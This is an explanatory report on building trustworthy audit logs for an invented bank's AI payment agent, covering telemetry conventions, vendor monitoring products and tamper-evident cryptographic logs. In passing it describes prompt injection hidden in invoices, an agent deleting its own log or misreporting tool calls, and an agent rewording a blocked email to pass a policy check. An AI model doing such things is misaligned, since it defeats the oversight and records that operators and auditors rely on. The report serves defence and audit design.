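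OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI, which a working group began in April 2024, are not final. In June 2026, the project moved them to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). According to Wang, the repository still marked them as "Development" on August 21, 2026, and had no official release. Some attribute names have already changed. Version 1.37 of the older conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for one name across 18 months of logs could miss half the events. The bank can still use the conventions, but it should store the version number with every event and keep a list of the changes.

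The default settings are a bigger problem for auditors. OpenTelemetry advises software not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, and it also makes tool-call arguments and results optional. With those defaults, the bank's log would show that the agent called the payment tool at 10:42, but not the amount or the account. For this reason, Nian and colleagues measure "action coverage", the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, separately from "record fidelity", the share of necessary fields that survive for each action. A log made with the default settings could score 100% on coverage and still be useless for checking a payment. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no event contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log holds.

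### Transcripts and payment records

A transcript of the model's prompts and responses does not prove that a payment took place. The model may generate a payment request that the gateway blocks or the payment system rejects. The transcript can also omit a payment that did happen. Suppose the payment system sends €18,240 but its confirmation gets lost. The framework reports a timeout to the agent, the agent tries again, and the bank pays twice. The payment system records both payments, but the transcript records the first as a failure.

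*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) handles such gaps by recording four things separately: the decision, the call the model generates, the dispatch of that call to the tool, and the change in the tool's data. The bank has to get the last of these from the payment system, not from the agent's own account of its work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes automatically comparing the tool calls an agent reports with the calls that separate software intercepts, to find any that the agent invented, left out, or reported with the wrong tool name or inputs.

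A payment record shows that the agent's login was used to send a sum to an account, but not what led to the payment. The entry would look the same if the agent had checked the invoice properly, misread the account number, or obeyed an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in the invoice. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent sends an email after looking up customer records. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and that the agent reworded it and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the rules.

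People can also blame the wrong party when they see only the outcome. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Even a complete transcript only partly explains a payment. It shows what the model read and wrote, including any reasoning the provider makes visible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers to record such reasoning, along with plans the agent rejected. These records are useful leads, but a model's written reasons may differ from what produced its answer, so an auditor should check them against the invoice and the supplier's file.

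### Why the agent needs no access to its log

The bank's agent reads documents from strangers. An attacker who can hide a payment instruction in an invoice can also hide an instruction to delete the log, and it will work if the agent has permission to delete logs. Even without an attacker, an agent asked to clear up old files or stop a stream of error messages may delete the log if that is the quickest way to do so.

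Letting the agent add events but not remove them only partly protects the log, because the agent could still add false ones. It is safer for the gateway to record every tool call under its own credentials, so that the agent needs no access to the log. The agent should also have no access to the settings that turn recording on and off.

Recording inside the agent's own program is also weaker because whoever controls the program can alter an event before it enters the log. OpenTelemetry lets developers attach code that can change prompts and responses before the program saves them, which has legitimate uses such as removing personal data. Protecting the stored log would not reveal such a change, since the log would have contained the altered version from the start. The bank should therefore keep at least one record created by software outside the agent's program.

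### What vendors let customers export

OpenAI's Compliance Platform, available to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, provides an append-only log of events in a customer's workspace and a second interface that returns data as it stands at the time of the request. OpenAI keeps the log events for 30 days and tells customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. If the bank's download program failed on March 1 and nobody noticed until April 15, about two weeks of events would be permanently lost.

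Changes to the interface can cause the same loss. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs and announced that it would remove the old route on June 5, giving customers three months to change their software. A bank that depends on such an export should check every day that new events arrive and send an alert when none do.

The other large vendors also offer ways to export logs. Anthropic introduced a Compliance API for its Claude Enterprise plan in 2025. Microsoft's Purview service logs the use of the Copilot assistant, and in 2025 it kept standard audit records for 180 days. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that run models from several companies, can save prompts and responses to storage in the customer's account, but the customer has to turn this on. Vendors change these terms often, so the bank should check the retention period in its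 own contract.

An export from a vendor's chat product would not contain the bank's payment sessions, because the bank built its payment agent itself and connects to the model through an API.

### How well investigators can reconstruct a session

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether saved logs from a simulated bank support the conclusions readers draw from them. Three AI models had acted as agents in the bank, with 11 tools for tasks such as paying bills. The researchers selected 96 sessions by a fixed rule and found 64 suitable. In each of the 64, they picked one value, such as the account number in a transfer, and asked AI investigators, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it had come from.

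In one session, the agent read a bill and sent money to the account number printed on it. It gave its source as "in-3", a label for one of the documents it had received. The log contained the bill, but the version the readers first saw had no list connecting labels to documents. Sonnet correctly answered that "in-3" was the bill, but nothing in the log supported that answer, since "in-3" could have been another document.

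Without the list, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases. But in the 28 cases where identifying the agent's source required the list, Sonnet made 26 unsupported claims, 22 of which happened to be correct, and Luna made 21, 12 of which were correct. With the list, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of those 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched values and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the list. When the log could not settle the question, the program reported that it couldn't be settled.

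The bank should save the list that connects each label to a document, and use ordinary software for checks that need only matching. An unsupported answer is a problem in an audit even when it is right, because the auditor can't tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones. Adding the agent's explanation to the log did not help readers find where a value had appeared. Luna found the right records in 60 of 64 cases from the tool log alone and in 55 with the explanation added. The sample was small, so Yun and colleagues do not claim that explanations do harm. They used no human investigators. They also removed the lists themselves, so the study does not show how often real companies lose them.

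*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people run on their own computers. An investigator could often trace an action from the tool call through the model's visible reasoning to the user's request. The study sorts actions into those the user ordered, those the agent inferred from an unclear order, those the agent started itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine. It also warns that a model may respond differently to the same input, so replaying a session may not reproduce the decision.

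Reconstructing what agents did is much harder without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes, so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. In a harder test without agent names, its agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers who rent a model usually lack, and it can't show whether a payment went through.

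None of these works measures how complete companies' logs are in practice. Nian and colleagues report 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, but they acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about log quality. Much of their other evidence comes from tools that team members built. The bank could measure its own coverage by running 100 test invoices through the agent, including some it should refuse and some that need a clerk, and counting how many of the expected events and fields reach the log.

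### Privacy, cost and secrets

At three US cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, the bank's 18 months of logs would cost about $20 a month to store. Commercial monitoring services charge far more, so many companies keep only a sample of sessions. Sampling works for finding slow software but not for an audit, because keeping one session in ten would lose 1,800 of the bank's 2,000 daily sessions. The bank should therefore send the full record to plain storage and sample only the copy that goes to the monitoring service.

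Logs can grow faster than expected because the agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with each call. A log of complete inputs therefore contains the invoice many times over. The bank can instead store each message once and list which messages went into each call. Investigators can use that list to recover the model's complete inputs, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues they need to reconstruct an incident.

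For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then see that a call failed without opening the invoice, and the bank can give auditors access to the content under stricter rules. The bank can also delete the content earlier than the rest of the record, but what remains will show little about why the agent paid.

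Personal data that is masked before it reaches the model can still appear in the log. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes how Salesforce's agent product replaces details such as social security numbers with placeholders before it sends a prompt to an outside model. Its audit trail, which the customer stores in its own Salesforce account, contains both the original prompt and the masked one, so anyone who can open the trail can read the original details.

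Passwords and access keys are a separate risk. They can end up in a log when a developer includes them in a tool's arguments or a tool returns them in an error message. Someone who steals such a log could use the keys to make payments. An auditor doesn't need the password itself, so the gateway should remove it before saving the event and record only which credential the agent used. Account numbers need different treatment because an auditor investigating a forged invoice mainly needs to know whether its account number matched the one on file, and can't tell if the log masks both numbers.

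*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that companies share redacted logs in a first incident report and fuller ones if investigators need them, and that they keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. The bank would do better to keep the full record of every payment until the yearly audit ends, since it is cheap to store, and to protect privacy by limiting who can open it. If the bank kept the content of large payments and clerk-referred cases for the full 18 months but deleted that of small routine payments sooner, it could lose evidence of forged invoices, which are designed to look routine, and content that an auditor needs when sampling ordinary payments.

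## Choosing who holds the storage, the keys and the power to read

To limit who can open its log, the bank first has to know who can open it now. The "control" that vendors promise customers over their records covers four separate powers: storing, decrypting, deleting and analysing them. A company can store its records and hold the key but still depend on someone else's software to find out what the records contain.

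### Four powers over a log

The party that stores the records decides where they are and who can copy them. Most companies rent storage, so a log in a bank's cloud account is on machines that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company keeps the files available, but its staff can't read them if the bank manages the encryption key well.

Cloud storage usually encrypts each file with its own key, then encrypts that key with the customer-managed key. To read an invoice in the log, a program must have the cloud's key service decrypt that file's key. The bank can give an employee, a program or another company permission to use the key service for this, and can withdraw it later. But withdrawing permission does not recover an invoice that a program has already decrypted and copied elsewhere.

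The bank can delete a record by removing the file or by destroying its encryption key. Write-once storage prevents only the removal. If the bank locks its log for 18 months but lets one administrator destroy the key, it could be left with files that nobody can read. Amazon's key service waits at least seven days before it destroys a key, so the bank can cancel the destruction if someone notices in time and is willing to stop it.

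Analysing means running software over the records and receiving the results. The software has to decrypt the text briefly, but the people who operate it don't need to see it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems both depend on this distinction. The provider still decides what the software looks for, and software designed to find cyberattacks may miss a wrong account number on an invoice.

### Four designs compared

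In the simplest design, the bank writes its own log and holds all four powers. On Amazon Bedrock, it can turn on an optional log of model calls, which stores prompts and responses and, according to AWS (Amazon's cloud business), each call's metadata. Anthropic advises Bedrock customers to use this log to store prompts and responses for their own evaluation. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic through its Claude Platform for developers has to record them in its own software. Anthropic's Compliance API can send the platform's activity records to outside security tools, but not the prompts and responses, according to Anthropic's help pages.

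The provider can instead write a log into the customer's cloud account. The customer then has the files and can delete them, but the provider chooses their contents and format. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) follows this design.

Under another arrangement, the provider stores the records and the customer manages the key. With Anthropic's version, eligible customers can also get logs that show when someone accesses the retained data. A customer-managed key does not by itself stop the provider's staff from reading the records, since those logs would have little purpose if the key shut Anthropic's staff out completely. OpenAI is developing a storage option in which, it promises, its staff would have no copy of the key and could not read even flagged content. Either provider could delete the records without the bank's consent.

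A third-party custodian is an independent company that holds a copy for the bank. If the contract forbids the custodian to delete records on the bank's instruction alone, the bank can no longer destroy the evidence by emptying its own storage. It could still destroy the key. To guard against this, the bank's software can encrypt each file's small key twice, once for the bank and once for an outside party such as its audit firm, so that either can open the file. The drawback is that a custodian is one more vendor holding sensitive data, which many regulated firms objected to when Anthropic proposed to store their prompts.

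| Design | Who stores | Who can decrypt | Who can delete | Who analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own log | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Provider writes into the customer's cloud account | Customer | Monitoring software; reports differ on the customer's staff | Customer | Software run by the provider or cloud company |
| Provider storage, customer-managed key | Provider | Customer, and the provider's software while the customer allows it | Provider, by removing files; customer, by destroying the key | Provider's software |
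| Third-party custodian | Custodian | Whoever has a key, ideally two parties | Custodian, under rules in the contract | Customer or auditor |

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on December 2 that regulated companies could run Claude in their own data centres through a product called AWS AI Factories. A bank that did so would know which building its prompts were in, but it would still have to find out who could decrypt, delete and analyse whatever the system stored there.

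### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards handles a request

EFS is open only to eligible organisations, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying does not guarantee access. Anthropic's September announcement described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a bank that has signed up for EFS should check which of them it has turned on.

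Suppose the bank uses EFS for its payment agent. It first creates a storage area with Amazon or Google, sets up a key, and gives the monitoring software permission to use both. The agent then sends Claude an invoice through the Messages API, Anthropic's ordinary interface for requests. Filters still check that single request in real time. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian news report that draws on Anthropic's documentation, notes that EFS doesn't replace these checks.

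After Claude replies, the system writes an encrypted record to the bank's storage. According to Exame, the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the system promptly deletes its temporary copies. Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners then have a copy. The bank must keep the record for 30 days, the period in Anthropic's June rule.

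During that time, automated software examines a rolling window of traffic, adding new requests as old ones drop out. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, and for stolen credentials. A thief who uses the bank's access key may send requests that each look normal, so the software compares them with the account's behaviour over time.

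If the software finds a likely problem, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the alert includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect the case from its cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the system its security team uses for other alerts.

On the Claude Platform, the bank's team has seven calendar days to review the flagged transcripts and respond. A case that arrived on Friday, December 18 would be due on Christmas Day. Help Net Security pointed out in September that customers would have to staff this queue themselves. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Metz reports that the company can't access the related data.

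Who runs the scans depends on where the bank buys the model. Help Net Security reported when the beta opened that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The beta also covers the Claude Platform and a version of it on AWS. Microsoft's Foundry service, which would use Microsoft's own storage, is due later.

EFS does not cover every feature of these platforms. The Claude Platform's exclusions include files uploaded through the Files API, the results of batch jobs, the containers where Claude runs code, and session data from Claude Managed Agents. If the bank's agent uploads each invoice as a file, a copy of the invoice stays with Anthropic even though the conversation about it goes to the bank. The bank can avoid this by putting the invoice in the message. EFS also excludes workspaces in HIPAA mode, so some health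 companies that need strict custody can't use it for patient data.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage, reading, writing, key operations and data transfer. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the storage fees would be "immaterial". That is plausible for the invented bank, since storing 30 days of its whole log would cost only about a dollar a month. The other charges depend on how often the software reads the data.

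In an early November version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1 to customers eligible for EFS, but only through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS would keep all traffic to those models for up to 30 days, and its staff might review what its filters flagged. AWS would not share the data with Anthropic. If a bank let Bedrock spread its requests across several regions, AWS would store each record in the region that processed the request, which an EU bank would need to consider under the GDPR.

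### Scan frequency, readability and early deletion

Reports do not make clear how often the scans run. Metz paraphrased Turow as describing "occasional 15-minute scans". Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* mentions "15-minute checks", but its source is the same interview. The phrase could mean that a scan lasts 15 minutes, covers 15 minutes of traffic or runs every 15 minutes. The first two readings are more likely, because scans every 15 minutes would add up to 96 a day, too many to be called occasional.

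The length of the rolling window is also unclear. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed it, which makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spreading requests over several weeks. A bank in the beta can at least measure how often the software reads its records by turning on access logging for its storage. The log of key use gives a less reliable count, because software can unlock a file's small key once and reuse it.

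The reports also conflict over whether the bank's staff can read the stored records. Exame, citing the documentation, writes that the records are in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Both could be right. A Safety Case gives the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, and the team might use these to look up the same conversations in the bank's own log. Alternatively, Anthropic might provide a tool that opens only the flagged transcripts. If the team has to use its own log, a bank without one would have a week to answer an alert about a conversation that nobody there could read. Until Anthropic clarifies this, the bank should assume that it needs a readable copy of the conversations, and save each request's identifier with it.

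The records may be in a protected format because they include the model's reasoning. Providers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, partly so that competitors cannot train their own models on it. If Anthropic wants its software to scan the full reasoning without giving it to customers, it has to store the records in a form that the customer's key alone does not open. This is a guess at Anthropic's motive, but it shows why a customer who holds a key may still be unable to read the records.

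The consequences are least clear if the bank deletes the records early or withdraws the software's access. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in September that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies", but Metz later reported that Anthropic still requires 30 days. The simplest way to reconcile the two reports is that 30 days is the minimum and the customer decides what happens afterwards. If so, a bank that deleted records on day ten would be breaking its terms.

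Press accounts of the beta do not describe a penalty for withdrawing a key. Anthropic could suspend the bank's access to the model or go back to storing the data itself. AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or do not answer its questions about suspected abuse, but it wrote this before the beta opened and did not mention withdrawn keys. The bank should get a written answer about what would happen, because an administrator who changed a key's permissions by mistake might stop supplier payments.

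### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI wants its check across related requests to catch cyberattacks and agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing to act after someone tells them to stop. The check works the same way whether the customer holds the content or only the key.

When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations.

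A dispute would go differently here than under EFS. Anthropic asks the customer to review each case and report back. OpenAI's announcement describes no such duty, but the company may restrict an account based on a category and a severity score. Suppose the bank's agent reads a supplier's report on a security weakness and OpenAI's software wrongly flags this as the start of an attack. The bank would have to find the conversation in its own systems and decide whether to disclose it. Without a readable log, it could deny wrongdoing but would have no record of the conversation to support the denial.

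The system is for eligible enterprise and API customers and excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI also promised a technical white paper with the September rollout, but it is unclear whether it met that date. Metz's November report on the two companies mentions neither the rollout nor the paper. The details may have changed since the August preview.

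Metz reported in November that OpenAI was also alpha testing "private inference", which would go further by hiding prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its models process them. Inference is the work a model does to produce an answer. Customers can't yet plan around the result because an alpha test is an early trial.

Under ordinary ZDR, the provider's computers handle readable text and then discard it, so the customer has to trust the provider to do so. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, a member of OpenAI's staff, proposes combining safety checks with two techniques that reduce the need for this trust. Confidential computing uses a processor that keeps data in a protected area which the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets that processor send a signed statement of which software it is running, which the customer's program can check before sending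 a prompt. The safety filters would also run inside the protected area. The talk doesn't establish which methods OpenAI's test uses.

Under private inference, as under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI could not contradict a bank that later altered its log of prompts. OpenAI might still know when requests arrived and how large they were.

### Why the bank still needs a separate audit log

If Exame's description is right, the bank could not use the EFS store as its audit log without Anthropic's help, even though it already pays for the storage. The bank's auditor could receive the files and the key and still be unable to read them. The bank would then depend on Anthropic to answer a request, which it had chosen customer-held storage to avoid.

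The same problem would arise under the EU AI Act if the bank used EFS for a high-risk agent. A regulator might well treat the store as under the bank's control, but logs the bank can't read would not help it monitor the agent.

Thirty days is also too short for the yearly audit. The bank may be able to keep the files longer, but they would still contain only what Anthropic chose to write.

EFS stores exchanges with the model, so the bank would still need the records from its gateway and payment system. The exclusions for the Files API and batch requests create further gaps. A company running agents on both Claude and an OpenAI model would also have two monitoring systems with different alerts.

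In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says large companies will have agents on several clouds and platforms and need to govern them together instead of through each vendor's separate controls. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. A log that the bank designs itself can at least put the events from every model and tool into one format.

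The bank should therefore run two stores. The EFS store would satisfy Anthropic's condition for using the model and expire after 30 days. The audit log would hold all 30 events of each session for 18 months in a form an auditor can read. The bank would store some prompts twice, at little extra cost.

The audit log should be in a different cloud account from the agent and the EFS store, so that a thief with the agent's credentials cannot reach all three. The bank can also divide the four powers among its own staff. The IT department could run the storage, the security team could manage the keys, and internal audit could have permission to read, with nobody able to delete alone. Senior management could still overrule all of them, so the bank should consider giving a second copy and a second key to a custodian.

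### The case for custody and the lack of a public audit

Customers' arguments for holding the data themselves mostly concern their obligations to other people. In statements Anthropic published with its September announcement, the data company Snowflake described confidentiality as a promise it makes to every customer. The payments company Stripe said it valued having its own security controls govern access and review. Another participant said the safeguards let it use AI in regulated, sensitive parts of its business that had been off limits. These companies hold other people's data, so when a provider keeps a copy, it affects many people who never agreed to it.

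Custody also lets the people who know the business judge an alert. A bank's security team can find out within an hour that a suspicious series of requests came from its own authorised test, while an outside reviewer would see only what looked like an attack. FIS, which supplies payment technology to banks, welcomed having flags go directly to its own security team. This works badly when the people who receive the alert are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI each also receive a limited signal, so a customer can't hide the alert completely, but neither provider can see enough to know whether the customer's explanation is true.

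Companies that helped design EFS made all of these statements before the beta opened, and Anthropic chose which to publish. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe have since evaluated the system in private testing, according to Abdullahi. Those tests are better evidence that it works in practice, but the companies ran them as customers deciding whether to use it.

Critics mainly object that outsiders have had to rely on the companies' own descriptions. When OpenAI previewed its system in August, The Next Web observed that the technical details were not public. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS*, a Spanish-language report on Anthropic's September announcement, cautioned that EFS's ability to detect abuse, limit false alarms and meet regulatory requirements still had to be evaluated at scale. Neither company's announcement cited an independent audit.

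The objection still appears to hold for EFS, since Help Net Security, Exame and Abdullahi describe the November beta without mentioning an audit. Either company may have commissioned one and shown it only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A large bank should ask for any such audit before signing, since its own supervisor is likely to ask about it too.

Van der Hout told Observer that when Amazon or another large cloud company supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agent and the security controls, customers still need ways to test that the controls work. This applies to EFS on Bedrock, where having AWS operate the scans keeps the content away from Anthropic. AWS then provides the storage, the key service, the environment where the scanning software runs and the access logs that the bank would use to check on AWS.

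The bank can test some claims without an auditor. Its access logs should show only the expected software reading the store, and the bank's security team could, with Anthropic's agreement, use a spare credential from an unusual location to see whether a Safety Case arrives. The bank can't check from outside that the system deletes temporary copies, or that the software sends Anthropic only the metadata it should. An independent auditor would need access to the provider's systems and code to check those claims. Even a favourable audit would cover only the provider's handling of the data, so an examiner would still need a way to tell whether the bank had changed its own log.

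## Making later changes and deletions detectable

To detect a change to the bank's log, an examiner has to compare the log with something the bank could not also have changed. With hashes and digital signatures, two standard cryptographic tools, a few dozen bytes held by an outsider are enough to check a month of records.

### Hashes, signatures and a chain of payments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who notes the hash of an event record in January can therefore check in October whether the bank has produced the same record, without having kept a copy.

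The software has to write each event in exactly the same way every time. "9600" and "9,600.00" have different hashes, so a change in formatting could make an export look tampered with when it wasn't.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer makes the signature with a private key, which is kept secret, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The signature doesn't show that the file's contents are true. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

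A hash chain links events by including each event's hash in the calculation of the next:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the event, `H` is the hash function, and `||` joins two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows three payments by the bank's agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Somebody later changes the second payment from €9,600 to €6,900.

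| Event | Content | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay €18,240 for invoice 4471 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pay €9,600 for invoice 4472, later edited to €6,900 | b04a | e83f |
| 3 | Pay €2,150 for invoice 4473 | 52d9 | 19c6 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that event 2 now hashes to e83f, while the log still contains b04a. Whoever edited the event could replace b04a with e83f, but then event 3's hash would no longer match, because it depends on event 2's hash. Deleting event 2 or swapping it with event 3 also breaks the chain.

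A change to the last event in a hash chain can go undetected because no later event exposes it. In a test of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, the log's chain revealed altered entries and forged signatures but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Their plain hash chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the final event each time.

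### Rebuilding the whole chain

A bank that holds the whole chain can change event 2 and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent chain with a false payment in it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' actions and logs its decisions, acknowledges that this rewrite is detectable only if an outside store holds a hash from before the change.

Rebuilding the chain takes too little work to deter tampering. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports recording about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core. At that speed, the bank could rebuild a month's chain of 1.8 million events in about 40 seconds. Its events may be larger than those in the test, but the job would still take minutes rather than days.

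Signing every event does not reveal later changes if the bank has the signing key, because the bank can sign the altered versions. Several designs for agents withhold the key only from the AI model. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt for each call, so the model can't invent a receipt for a call that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) similarly provides no way to sign the model's own prose. These are sensible defences against a model that makes things up, but the company that runs the software could still forge a receipt.

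*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that when a company claims its logs are "complete and tamper-proof", an auditor should check the chain and signatures against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. Even then, the auditor can confirm only that the log matches the checkpoint, not that it is tamper-proof.

### Keys that the logging machine erases

In the 1990s, researchers worked on the related problem of protecting a log on a machine that an attacker may later take over. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the goal in 1997 as "forward integrity", meaning that an attacker who breaks in should not be able to falsify earlier entries undetected. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) gave a way to achieve this with little computation.

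Their logging machine starts with a secret key, `A_0`, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each event, it does the following:

1. It adds the event to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new link. Only someone with that key can produce a valid code.
3. It hashes the key to make the next one, `A_(j+1) = H(A_j)`, and permanently erases the old key.

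If an attacker takes over the bank's gateway at 2 pm, he finds the current key but can't compute the morning's keys from it. He can delete the morning's events, but he can't write replacements with valid codes. The trusted machine still has `A_0`, so it can recompute every key and will detect the tampering when it next checks the log.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. They add that cryptography can't prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also say their method is useful only where the machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine. The bank's gateway normally has such a connection, so it could send each event to a separate account as it happens.

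Anyone who knows `A_0`, including the party that checks the log, can forge the whole log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from verifying it, so an auditor could check the bank's log without being able to forge it.

None of this stops an owner who was dishonest from the start. The bank could save a copy of every key instead of erasing it, then use the copies months later to forge a new log. Kelsey himself cautioned, in a message that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Forward integrity therefore helps against an outside attacker or an employee who gains access later, but not against management that controls the machine throughout.

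### Merkle trees and their proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes a harsher assumption, that the party that writes and signs the log is completely untrustworthy. Outsiders check the log by repeatedly asking that party for proofs. With a plain hash chain, these proofs are too large to be practical. To show that one event is in a chain of 80 million, a logger might have to send 800 megabytes, whereas the paper's prototype sent three kilobytes.

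The software makes later changes detectable by arranging hashes of the logged events in a Merkle tree. It hashes each event, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any event changes its hash, the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an event belongs to a log with a particular root. Suppose an auditor who already has the root asks the bank for the record of the €18,240 payment. The bank sends the event and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the event, joins the result with the first neighbouring hash, and hashes the pair. She repeats this with the neighbouring hash at each level up the tree. If the final hash matches her root, the event was in the log when that root was computed.

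Each level halves the number of hashes, so the proof grows slowly. A tree with 21 levels has room for about 2.1 million events, enough for the bank's 1.8 million a month, and a proof takes at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes, or 672 bytes. In a tree covering the full 18 months, a proof takes at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. The auditor can check one payment without seeing any of the others, whereas with the hash chain described above she would need the content of every later event.

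A consistency proof shows that the bank has only added to its log. Suppose an auditor has one root from when the log had three events and another from when it had seven. The bank sends her four hashes: one for events 1 and 2 together, one for event 3, one for event 4, and one for events 5 to 7 together. She combines the first two to recompute the old root, and all four to recompute the new one. If both match the roots she already has, events 1 to 3 have not changed.

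The prototype is fast enough for the bank, whose agent produces less than one event a second on average. It processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures. Crosby and Wallach's slides also report more than 8,000 audits a second.

A log with this structure is tamper-evident only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach note that if the logger knows nobody will audit an event or a root, it can change that event or root without being detected. Their design also assumes at least one incorruptible auditor.

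### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a signed summary of the log at one moment, containing the tree's root, the number of events and the time. If the log later has fewer events than the checkpoint recorded, some have been deleted. If only the bank holds the checkpoints, it can change the log, rebuild the tree and sign new checkpoints. It can't do this undetected if an outside party, called a witness, receives and keeps the originals. The witness could be the bank's audit firm, its supervisor or a public log.

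Each time the bank sends a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the previous one. If the proof is valid, the witness can discard the old checkpoint, because the new one covers the same history. The witness never sees an invoice or an account number, so it is much less intrusive than a custodian with a full copy, although it does learn how busy the agent was. It can't restore lost records. If the bank destroys its only copy, the checkpoint shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

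The witness should use its own clock to record when each checkpoint arrived, because the bank chooses the time written in the checkpoint. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, takes a similar approach to receipts signed by the services that an agent calls. When a signing key has been stolen, his system relies on the time at which a public log accepted a receipt, because a thief could backdate the time in the receipt.

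One witness may not be enough if different examiners see different checkpoints. The bank could keep two logs, one with the payments on forged invoices and one without, and show the first to its auditor and the second to its regulator. Each log would have valid signatures and a correct tree. Someone would detect the fraud only by comparing checkpoints from both logs and finding two different roots for the same number of events. Those checkpoints would also be strong evidence against the bank, because it signed both.

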